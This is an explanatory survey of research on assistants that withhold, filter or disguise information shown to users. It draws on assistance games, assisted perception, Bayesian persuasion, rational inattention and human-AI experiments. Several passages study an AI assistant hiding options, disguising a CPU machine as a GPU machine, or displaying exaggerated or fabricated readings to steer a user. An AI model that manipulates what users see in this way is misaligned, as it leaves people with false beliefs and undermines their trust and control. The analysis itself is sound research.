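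Often the best assistant reveals more than it has to. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average.

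In this example the assistant has no private information, meaning that the user could work out everything the assistant observes from her own observations. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with the user's observations. As in the free-information theorem, a user who does well with a garbled observation can do equally well with the full one by garbling it herself.

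### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

An assistant with private information may have reason to restrict what the user observes. Suppose the user asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA she can install. Only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant can see which ones are compatible, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. She earns 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

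The best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks from the full list succeeds one time in three. With the filtered list she always succeeds, and she doesn't need to know that the assistant has filtered it.

This incentive disappears if the assistant has a free and unlimited communication channel to the user. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies then has no interfering actions. For example, the assistant could show all six versions and mark the two that work. They add that real messages take the user time and effort and may be misunderstood, so they expect the incentive to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

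Whether the filtered list is less informative than the full list depends on what the user knows about the filter. If she knows only that the assistant has removed some versions, she has lost information. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, she learns which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. But she can no longer tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible.

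Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes in this sense if another policy with the same effects on the world and the reward would give a strictly more informative observation to a user who takes the assistant's policy into account. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one and has the user garble her own observations, so that she acts as before and the reward stays the same. Showing that these replacements eventually stop takes some care.

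The theorem assumes that the user plays her part in the optimal pair, so it does not apply to a user who follows a simpler rule or makes mistakes.

### Disguising options to learn what she wants

Sometimes the user has private information that the assistant needs. In another of the paper's examples, a user chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, but it will later have to choose a machine for her.

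If both machines on offer today are CPU machines, the user picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about which type of machine she prefers, which matters later. It can instead make one of them look like a GPU machine and see which she takes. Emmons and colleagues set the reward at 1 for the right brand today and 10 for the right type of machine later. The table adds the assumption that she is equally likely to prefer either type and either brand.

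| When both machines are CPU machines | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows them as they are, and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She follows a code: machine 1 means "I prefer GPUs", machine 2 "I prefer CPUs" | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She picks her favourite and tells the assistant which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

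The code works as well as the disguise without any interference, so the general theorem still holds. But Emmons and colleagues consider the code implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on it beforehand and she would have to ignore her own preference about today's machines. If she instead takes what is best for her now, the assistant has to interfere, and this time it also interferes at the level of whole policies.

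Messages from the assistant do not remove its incentive to restrict what the user observes, because the user has the information the assistant lacks, but free communication in both directions does remove it. Emmons and colleagues agree that the assistant could ask the user about a single decision. They have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden.

### Hiding the stakes from a user who chooses noisily

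The remaining incentive arises from the user's mistakes, even when neither player has private information. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, a standard model of noisy choice. If option a has expected payoff U(a), she chooses it with probability

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / (sum of e^(βU(b)) over all options b).

The number β measures how reliably the user chooses the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always chooses the best option. For any β in between, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

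In the paper's example, the user must run a command with one of two flags (settings). The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. Either flag could be the better one, and all four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can show her the manual page ("man"), which gives the exact values, or a short summary ("tldr"), which says only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. With β = 1, her results are as follows.

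| Document | Wrong when the better flag is worth 1 | Wrong when it is worth 7 | Wrong overall | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 26.9% | 0.09% | 13.5% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.928 |

Both documents identify the better flag, so a user who never made mistakes would get 4 from either. A noisy user makes more than seven times as many mistakes with the fuller document as with the summary. She becomes careless when she reads that the better flag is worth only 1, and the summary prevents this by hiding how little is at stake.

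Emmons and colleagues explain the result by saying that the manual page is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret, but their formula doesn't include length or complexity. A thousand-page manual that gave the same two numbers would lead to the same mistakes. If the better flag were always worth 4, there would be no reason in the model to prefer the summary. To represent a document that confuses people, the model would need a lower β for longer documents.

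The summary's advantage also depends on β. The manual page is better when β is below about 0.77, because the user is then so erratic that she needs to know when a lot is at stake. At β = 0.5 she gets 3.709 from the manual page and 3.523 from the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that more information is never worse when β is small enough. They also prove that if the extra detail never changes which option is best, hiding it helps when β is large enough, although their appendix prints the inequality for this second result backwards. The summary's advantage then shrinks as mistakes become rarer, from 0.066 at β = 1 to 0.003 at β = 5.

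Better communication would not remove this incentive, because the manual page already contains everything the assistant knows. The incentive disappears if the user reliably picks the better option, or if she is so erratic that she does better with the manual page. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study the same kind of noise in Bayesian persuasion where the receiver has two actions. They identify conditions under which the best policy for a fully rational receiver stays best or nearly best for a noisy one, and they look for policies that work when the sender does not know how noisy the receiver is.

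### The same mistakes with a different meaning

These error rates follow the same formula as those of Bloedel and Segal's manager, with λ equal to 1/β, and hiding the stakes improved the manager's decisions too. In the rational inattention model, however, the user accepts mistakes because avoiding them takes effort, whereas a noisy user gains nothing from hers.

The table applies both interpretations to the flags, with β = 1 and λ = 1.

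| Document | Material payoff | Attention cost if she is rationally inattentive | Net payoff if rationally inattentive | Net payoff if noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 3.862 | 0.398 | 3.464 | 3.862 |
| Summary | 3.928 | 0.603 | 3.325 | 3.928 |

A rationally inattentive user is better off with the manual page, and an assistant that gives her effort more than about a third of its full weight should show her the page. A noisy user is better off with the summary by every measure and would ask for it herself if she understood her own mistakes, so hiding the stakes from her need not be paternalistic.

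In this example, an observer who saw only the user's choices could not tell which kind of user she was. Changing how often each flag is right would reveal it, but raising the stakes would not, because both kinds make fewer mistakes when more depends on the answer. Suppose flag 1 is better nine times in ten, the better flag is always better by 1, and today the page recommends flag 2. The noisy user follows the recommendation 73% of the time. The formulas imply that the page isn't worth reading for the rationally inattentive user, so she always takes flag 1.

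Research on AI assistance uses both models. For example, *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) builds on rational inattention.

### Hiding products from a simulated shopper

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products both conveys and destroys information. A user chooses one of five products. Each has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them. The assistant can hide a fixed number of products, from none to four. The user picks among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she sees. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest values of the other quality, counting any value it has not seen as 0.5.

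They varied β from 0.01 to 100 and ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The assistant knew the second quality of two products. The table gives the exact averages at the two extremes, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
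| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

The simulation shows the same pattern. At β = 0.01, the assistant should hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she becomes more reliable, hiding many products wastes information she can observe herself.

An erratic user gains the most from having products hidden, because she can no longer choose a hidden product by mistake. With the flags, she needed the full information, since the summary left both options open and hid only the difference between them.

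In separate trials, Emmons and colleagues varied how many products the assistant knew about. When it knew about none, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The best number to hide grew as it knew about more products. If it knows the second quality of all five products and the user always picks the best-looking one, hiding two or three raises her average payoff from 1.333 to 1.417. Telling her all five numbers would raise it to 1.477, provided she could add them up correctly. None of these trials involved people, and Emmons and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

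### What the user believes about what she sees

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, meaning that what she thinks 70% likely is true 70% of the time. She applies Bayes's rule, treating the policy as part of the process that produces her observations. In the cluster example, suppose the four combinations of machines are equally likely and the assistant disguises every pair of CPU machines. She then knows that a GPU machine on her screen is real only half the time, so the interference makes her less certain but does not bias her beliefs.

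She can do the same if the assistant changes its policy over time according to a rule she knows. Even a rough idea of the policy is enough, provided the probabilities she assigns to the possible policies are calibrated.

If she takes her observations at face value, she may choose well and still believe something false. The user with the filtered list of CUDA versions installs one that works, but she also concludes that the other eight are unavailable, when four of them are available but incompatible with her other software. If she later changed that software so that one of the four would run, she would not know to try it. The disguised cluster machine would mislead her more directly, since she might believe she had been working on a GPU.

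### Altering observations to correct a bias

An earlier system, described in *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020), relied on users taking what they saw at face value. It was designed to help people who misjudge their situation, such as a pilot who cannot follow every instrument at once or a driver who overestimates distances. The system couldn't change how users form beliefs, so it changed what they saw to make their beliefs accurate.

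At each step, their assistant receives the true observation and works out its own beliefs about the state. It then considers the observations it could show the user and predicts what she would believe after each. It shows her the one that minimises

D(assistant's beliefs ‖ user's predicted beliefs),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The assistant doesn't need to know what she is trying to do, because it aims only to give her an accurate picture.

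The assistant needs a model of how the user forms beliefs. If it doesn't have one, it asks her after each attempt what her goal was and computes a nearly optimal way of reaching it. It then looks for the pattern of misperception that would make her actual moves sensible. This method assumes that she acts well on mistaken beliefs, whereas the Boltzmann rule assumes that she has the right beliefs but acts on them unreliably.

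Twelve people, eleven of them men, each tried four tasks.

| Task | The user's difficulty | What the assistant showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Sees one row of pixels at a time | The most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Driving game | The picture freezes for a quarter of a second at a time | A prediction of the current picture | Higher scores (significant at the 0.1% level) |
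| Finding a goal on a grid | Does not know where some landmarks are | Only distinctive landmarks that she knows | Reached the goal faster (1% level) |
| Landing a spacecraft | Tends to land at an angle | An exaggerated tilt indicator | Less tilt (5% level) |

Only the digit and grid tasks involved filtering. In the driving game the assistant made up pictures, and in the landing game it displayed a false angle. In the digit task, the assistant's gain over showing random rows was small, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, but its gain over showing the rows from top to bottom was much larger.

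The grid task most resembles the dispatches and alerts in the previous section. When the assistant assumed that users knew every landmark, it kept mentioning distinctive ones they could not place. After it learned from earlier players which landmarks people ignored, it stopped mentioning those, and users reached the goal faster.

Practice may account for some of the improvement in the grid and landing games, because the trained assistant had to learn from unassisted play and so everyone used it last. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance jumped as soon as the assistant was switched on. They also could not measure what their participants believed, so they could not confirm that more accurate beliefs caused the improvement. They could check this with simulated users, who had to find their way through a house by hearing about one nearby object at a time. When the assistant chose the object,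 the simulated users reached the goal every time instead of 73% of the time and needed 39 steps instead of 71. Their beliefs about their location also became more accurate.

The method assumes that the user does not change how she interprets what she sees. Suppose she perceives every tilt as two thirds of its true size. When the lander tilts by 6 degrees, the assistant shows 9 and she perceives 6. If she learned about the exaggeration and corrected for it, she would perceive 4, as she would without the assistant. But Reddy and colleagues describe the problem as small tilts being hard to see. In that case, a known exaggeration could still help, as a magnifying glass does. They report that users tended to perform better when they adapted to the assistant.

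### Later assistants

Later work has made the models of users' errors more detailed. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a user who forgets. She has to look at an object in a maze and then walk to the exit marked with the same object, but she may forget it at any step. Like Reddy and colleagues, they assume that she acts sensibly on her mistaken beliefs. Their assistant estimates how forgetful she is from her moves, and the average error of this estimate falls by 90% within 45 steps. The assistant can then do nothing, remind her of what she saw for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones and direct the most forgetful. All the users were simulated, and the assistant supplied information rather than withholding it.

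Finding an optimal pair of policies is extremely hard in general, so other researchers have worked on computing good ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) fixes a model of the user and searches for the assistant's best response to it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who learn over many rounds, where the assistant observes only the user's actions. Its algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best pair's long-run reward, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

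*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) is the recent work closest to filtering for real people. It trains a system to decide when to show supporting information to someone making a decision. When disclosure is limited, the best rule is to show the information whenever it is expected to reduce the person's errors by more than a threshold. On benchmark datasets, this approach did better than showing everything or nothing, whether the information was helpful or harmful. In two user studies, people could do better when the system chose what to show than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. A further comparison suggests this may be partly because people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

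## What the sender must know, and why it must be bound

The assistants that worked best in these tests had a model of the user's mistakes. A sender who withholds information to keep a reader's attention needs similar knowledge, because the right amount to withhold depends on how much effort it takes her to read. He also has to keep to his policy once he knows the facts, and she has to trust his motives.

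### Misjudging the cost of attention

Take the teacher and student again, with the three answers equally common and a true κ of 0.75. He should present 17.1% of the true and false statements as uncertain, which reduces her expected loss to 0.114. Suppose he believes that κ is 0.6. By the test in Lipnowski and colleagues, he expects her to read everything as long as a statement labelled "uncertain" really is uncertain with probability at most

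√((2 − 0.6) / (3 × 0.6)) = 0.882.

He therefore downplays only 6.7% of the true and false statements. But at her true κ the limit is 0.745, so she skims.

Her loss follows from the way she skims. Call the probability of 0.882 z. She sorts the statements into two groups without trying to recognise the uncertain ones, so a third of each group is really uncertain. Since only a share z of the statements labelled "uncertain" really are, those statements must make up 1/(3z) of each group. Their average value is 0, and the rest of the group is entirely true or entirely false. Her best answers are therefore

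±(1 − 1/(3z)) = ±0.622,

and her expected loss is 0.667 − 0.622² = 0.280. Under full disclosure it would have been 0.222. Her net payoff also falls, from −0.389 to −0.425, so this filter hurts her by both measures.

The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs, always with a true κ of 0.75.

| κ the teacher believes | What he does | How she reads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | Discloses everything | Skims | 0.222 |
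| 0.6 | Downplays 6.7% | Skims | 0.280 |
| 0.7 | Downplays 13.5% | Skims | 0.334 |
| Just under 0.75 | Downplays almost 17.1% | Skims | 0.361 |
| 0.75 | Downplays 17.1% | In full | 0.114 |
| 0.8 | Downplays 20.7% | In full | 0.138 |
| 6/7 to 1.5 | Merges "uncertain" with "false" | In full | 0.167 |
| 1.75 | Divides the uncertain statements unequally | In full | 0.200 |

If the teacher overestimates κ, he hides more than he needs to, but she still reads everything he shows her, so she loses only the extra hidden statements. If he underestimates it, he hides too little to make her read in full. She still skims, and each hidden statement makes her two groups less accurate. A small underestimate therefore does more damage than a large one, because he hides more. Any belief between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves her worse off than full disclosure, but no overestimate up to 2 does.

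If the teacher thinks κ is above 2, he expects her to ignore everything, so silence and full disclosure look equally good to him. He should disclose, because if he is wrong and κ is really 0.75, silence gives her a loss of 0.667 instead of 0.222.

A sender who is unsure of κ should not tune the lesson to the middle of his range. Suppose he thinks κ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. If he tunes the lesson to 0.75, the receiver reads it in full half the time and skims it the other half, for an average loss of 0.237. Tuning it to 0.85 gives a loss of 0.163 for any κ in that range.

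If his range is wider, he can merge the uncertain statements with the false ones, which gives a loss of 0.167 at any κ up to 1.5. Just above 1.5, however, she ignores such a lesson and loses 0.667, whereas full disclosure would have given a loss of 0.222. She cannot skim a policy with only two messages, so the loss from underestimating κ is larger.

### The temptation to exaggerate

Even a sender who knows κ exactly may not keep to his own policy. Bloedel and Segal study the case where he cannot commit and his messages are cheap talk, meaning they are free to send and nobody can check them. They find that a sender who shares the receiver's material payoff can tell her at most the sign of the state. In the manager's case, the analyst can tell her whether a project gains or loses, but not how much.

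The analyst has a reason to exaggerate because the manager reads more carefully when more is at stake. Suppose λ is 1, projects are worth ±0.5, ±2 or ±6 with equal probability, and she expects exact reports. She approves a project reported as gaining 2 with probability 88.1%, and one reported as gaining 6 with probability 99.75%. An analyst who sees a gain of 2 wants her to approve it for certain, so he writes 6. He has the same reason to inflate every other gain and every loss. She comes to expect this, and "gains 6" comes to mean only that the project gains something.

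The analyst does not want to mislead her about what to do, and each exaggeration would help her if she still believed it. Once she stops believing the exaggerations, she can no longer tell close calls from projects that matter. With these values, if the analyst cannot commit to a reporting rule, only a bare recommendation remains credible, and it leads to worse decisions than exact reporting would.

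The value of commitment depends on the projects. If they are worth only ±2 or ±6, a bare recommendation is already the best policy that treats gains and losses alike, so the analyst loses nothing without commitment. In the earlier example where nine projects in ten were good, a bare recommendation wasn't worth her attention, so without commitment the analyst conveys nothing and she approves every project unread.

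The teacher faces the opposite temptation, to reveal too much. His policy requires him to present some true statements as uncertain, but he can see that labeling any one of them "true" would spare the student a loss of 1. If he gives in every time, he discloses everything, she skims the lesson, and her expected loss rises from 0.114 to 0.222. Withholding works only if he is willing to let her make some mistakes he could have prevented.

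### What can stand in for commitment

One substitute for commitment is a restricted vocabulary. If the teacher's form has only two boxes, "true" and "not true", then at κ = 0.75 the student reads it in full and answers 1 for "true" and −½ for "not true". For an uncertain statement, "not true" gives her a loss of 0.25 and "true" a loss of 1, so the teacher ticks "not true" without having promised to. He has no better option than the accurate box for true or false statements either. Her expected loss is 0.167, which is higher than under downplaying with commitment but lower than under full disclosure.

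A sender can also bind himself by staying ignorant. An analyst who has learned only whether a project gains or loses cannot exaggerate how much. Kamenica's review describes the same substitute for commitment when senders' messages are verifiable.

Misreporting may also carry a penalty, such as losing a reputation or a job. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, study a sender who publicly designs an investigation, sees the result in private, and then reports it, with a penalty that depends on what he saw. They give conditions under which he reveals the result in full. Under the best policy in the manager's example, the analyst reports the ±0.5 projects exactly and gives a recommendation on the rest. If he passed off a gain of 0.5 as a clear "approve", he would raise the project's chance of approval from 62% to 98%, which is worth 0.18 to him. A penalty above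 0.18 would keep him to the policy, but to impose it somebody would have to find out what he had seen.

Linhares and Monte avoid the problem by letting a firm choose how hard its product information is to process instead of what it reveals. The firm chooses before it knows whether the product suits the customer, so she can't infer anything about its quality from the difficulty. If the firm could change the difficulty later, they suggest treating their results as an upper limit on what it could gain.

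### The same tools in a seller's hands

Commitment protects the receiver only if the sender commits to a policy that serves her. Bloedel and Segal also consider a sender who wants her to act regardless of the state, such as an online retailer who wants a sale. They find that he may distract her with detailed information about the states in which his interests conflict with hers.

Suppose, for example, that a product is equally likely to be worth −6, −2, 2 or 6 to a customer, and that λ is 1. The law forbids the retailer from describing a bad product as good, so he can choose only how much detail to give.

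| What he reports | Products she buys | Buys one worth −2 | Passes up one worth 2 | Her material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exact value | 50% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 1.873 |
| Only "good" or "bad" | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.928 |
| Exact values for bad products, only "good" for the rest | 52.5% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 1.898 |

A benevolent retailer would choose the second row, and one who wants sales would choose the third. The retailer who wants sales tells the customer exactly how bad each bad product is, so she reads the milder warnings less carefully and buys some of those products by mistake. He gives no such detail about the good products, and she rarely fails to buy one.

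In Linhares and Monte's model, suppose a good product is worth 1 to the customer, a bad one is worth −0.5, and 30% of products are good. If she learns nothing, she doesn't buy, and if learning takes no effort, she buys 30% of the time. Their formulas imply that the firm sells most when λ is about 0.63. She then forms only a rough impression and buys 37% of the time, and about two in five of her purchases are bad. Her material payoff is 0.15, half of what she would get if learning took no effort.

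If a bad product cost her 1 instead of 0.5, she would be more cautious, and the firm would sell most by being fully transparent. Linhares and Monte conclude that ending a replacement or recycling scheme that reduces the loss from bad purchases could make consumers better off. A rule that only requires disclosure may not help, because the firm can pad what it discloses.

Inattention can also work against a self-interested sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor left the judge as well off as if she had heard no evidence. If reading his report took any effort, she would leave it unread and acquit. If reading takes a fixed effort of 0.05, on a scale where a just verdict is worth 1, he has to incriminate fewer innocent defendants to make the report worth reading. The conviction rate then falls from 60% to 55%, and the share of just verdicts rises from 70% to 75%, although the judge's effort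 uses up the whole gain. Dall'Ara proves a similar result for receivers whose outside options the sender does not know. The sender provides more information when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. According to Dall'Ara, Wei (2021) found the same in a model where the receiver can skim.

### Could the receiver tell?

In these models the receiver knows the policy, so the customer knows that the retailer gives exact figures only for bad products. But giving those figures could easily look like candour. A real customer would have to judge the retailer by results, and he does well by that measure because her decisions are better than under full disclosure.

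She would learn very little from her purchases. She would buy 13.0% of the mildly bad products under the retailer's policy and 11.9% under full disclosure. To detect that difference at a 5% significance level with 80% power, she would need to see about 14,000 such products under each policy. She would pass up 1.6% of the mildly good products under the retailer's policy and 11.9% under full disclosure, a difference she could detect with about 90 such products under each. But she doesn't buy the products she passes up, so she would learn their value only if someone else told her.

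Asking the receiver whether she would rather have everything doesn't settle the matter either. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, her net payoff is never higher than under full disclosure, whoever withholds the information. She would therefore ask either a benevolent or a selfish sender for everything, and the benevolent sender would refuse.

Making everything harder to read reveals more about the sender's motives than burying one detail. For any given policy, a higher λ never improves the receiver's decisions or raises her net payoff, so a benevolent sender has no reason to increase it across the board. He may still have reason to bury one detail, as the analyst did when he put the amounts in an appendix.

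Competition or independent checking could give the receiver some protection. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2019) studies rival senders. In this kind of model, a single self-interested sender never offers an inattentive receiver full information, but competition can change that.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018) studies a buyer who can investigate a product herself after hearing the seller's recommendation. Suppose a good match is worth 1 to her, a bad one is worth −1, and 30% of products are good matches. If she can't investigate, the seller recommends 60% of products, half of those are good matches, and she gains nothing on average. If she can investigate at an entropy cost of λ = 1.5, his recommendations have to be right 66% of the time, or she will check them. He then sells 45% of the time, and she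 gains 0.146 on average without investigating.

Being able to check does not always help the buyer. Matysková gives examples with more than two actions in which the seller responds by disclosing much less, leaving the buyer worse off than if she could not check. This can happen when the seller particularly dislikes one of the buyer's possible actions or wants to influence which options she considers.

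### One policy for many readers

A teacher must choose one lesson for a whole class of students who differ. Suppose half have a κ of 0.6 and half a κ of 0.8, and all three answers are again equally common.

| Lesson | Loss at κ = 0.6 | Loss at κ = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate lesson for each group | 0.045 | 0.138 | 0.091 |
| One lesson tuned to 0.8 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| One lesson tuned to 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.280 | 0.162 |
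| Full disclosure | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

A lesson tuned to the less attentive students still beats full disclosure, but the more attentive students lose three times as much as they would with a lesson tuned to them. Tuning the lesson to the more attentive students, at 0.6, is better for the class average only if they make up more than about 60% of the class.

Offering both lessons and letting each student choose would not solve the problem. Every student would prefer the lesson tuned to 0.6 because it hides less. A student with a κ of 0.8 would have a net payoff of −0.435 with that lesson and −0.499 with the one tuned to her own κ, even though her exam loss would be 0.280 instead of 0.138. For the same reason, she would claim to be more attentive than she is, so the teacher can't rely on her to tell him her κ.

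Filtering can also fail because of what a student already knows. Suppose κ is 0.75 and the teacher, believing that all three answers are equally common, labels 17.1% of the true and false statements "uncertain". One student knows that 40% of the questions on this exam are uncertain, with the rest split equally between true and false. For her, a statement labelled "uncertain" is uncertain with probability 0.796, which is above the limit of 0.745. She therefore skims, and her expected loss is 0.352, compared with 0.240 under full disclosure.

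Dall'Ara analyses a sender whose receivers privately know both their attention cost and their outside option, which is how good an offer must be before they accept it. The sender, however, is self-interested and wants everyone to accept. The paper's first theorem shows that he gains nothing by offering a menu of information policies. For any menu from which each receiver picks the policy meant for her, some single policy leads every receiver to the same effort and action as the menu does. The sender would still do better if he could see each receiver's attention cost and outside option and tailor the policy to them.

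To see how large that advantage can be, suppose attention is free and a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the buyers will buy if they expect a quality of at least 0.6, and the other half if they expect at least 0.8. A seller who knew each buyer's requirement could sell to the first group 80% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. With one policy for everyone, he can sell at most 45% of the time. The less demanding buyers benefit from his ignorance, because a tailored policy would leave them no better off than not buying, while under the single policy they sometimes buy expecting a quality above 0.6.

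A benevolent sender would not need to know the attention costs of Dall'Ara's receivers. Because these receivers cannot choose which parts of a message to learn, full disclosure is best for all of them.

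## How AI assistants select evidence, and what has been measured

An AI assistant that answers a question from fifty documents filters them by choosing which findings to include, how precisely to state them and how much of the original uncertainty to keep. In the sender-receiver models, the sender knew how much effort reading took and which cases mattered, and followed a rule that the receiver knew. Recent experiments show how people respond when an AI system gives them more or less information, though most of these experiments use something much simpler than a written answer, such as a single probability.

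### How much of an AI's assessment to show

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, had estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the economists adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they reported.

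In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues used their answers to estimate V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI shows them the probability x. If accuracy depends only on the number shown, they can use V to predict how any coarser display would affect accuracy.

According to their estimates, people are right 73% of the time when they see an AI probability of 0.24, 64% when they see 0.57 and 79% when they see 0.81. Suppose the AI rates 42% of a batch of statements at 0.24 and the other 58% at 0.81. People who see the exact probabilities would classify 76% of the batch correctly. If the display merged the two groups and showed the average, 0.57, for every statement, they would classify only 64% correctly. Merging lowers accuracy wherever V is convex, and the estimated V was approximately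 convex over its whole range. So when people made the final decision, the best policy was to show them the AI's exact probability.

In September 2024, the economists tested this prediction on 2,000 new participants. Each judged statements under five policies, two of which let the AI classify the statements for which its confidence was fairly high. In the table, those statements count as taking no human time.

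| Policy | Correct | Seconds per statement | Used outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 | 63% |
| People decide and see one of three probabilities (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 72.5% | 44.6 | 63% |
| People decide and see only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48.3 | 69% |
| AI decides when fairly sure; people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20.0 | 27% |
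| AI decides when fairly sure; people see only an average for the rest | 74.7% | 16.0 | 22% |

If the AI had classified everything, it would have been right 73.3% of the time.

Withholding the AI's probability made participants work harder and do worse. They spent almost four seconds longer on each statement, and their accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points. The juror in the courtroom example had better evidence to turn to, but these participants' own research was a poor substitute for the AI's probability. Using their own research, they judged 68.9% of the statements correctly, compared with about 65% if they had called every statement true.

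Reducing the AI's assessment to three values made no measurable difference to people's accuracy or effort in this task. V is nearly linear within each of the three bands, so merging the probabilities inside a band loses little.

The predicted accuracy for people without AI help was 67.3%, slightly below the actual 68.9%. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because people also find it easier to judge the statements the AI is sure about. Accuracy therefore depends slightly on factors other than the number shown, though the other predictions were close to the results.

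### Whether a confident AI makes people careless

In the first stage, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. For the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared participants who saw the AI's probability with those who did not. They also estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they knew or found out for themselves.

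| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in seconds spent | Change in use of outside sources | Change in accuracy of people's own information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 | −7.4 points | −2.7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 | −10.6 points | −0.3 points |

Confident AI output reduces people's own effort, mostly where the AI is most likely to be right. The quality of their own information clearly suffered only for statements the AI judged false. But participants finished sooner instead of spending the saved time on the doubtful statements, and they used outside sources slightly less often for those statements too. This weakens the case for filtering in the attention models, which depends on the receiver reading what remains more carefully.

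Other experiments have found a stronger effect. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick's account of a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications by mathematical ability. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Agarwal and colleagues report that more precise AI assessments cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters decided better with a less informative signal, which is closer to what the attention models describe. In terms of V, their curve must bend downwards somewhere, so a designer could gain by blurring part of the signal. No one could have predicted from theory alone that recruiters would respond this way and fact-checkers would not.

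The fact-checkers' larger problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. They would have done better to copy the AI's probability when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Of the statements they reported as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight fact-checkers gave to the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

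*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although extra information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. The evidence an assistant should keep would then depend on what its user already knows, and a filter that ranks evidence by general importance doesn't account for that.

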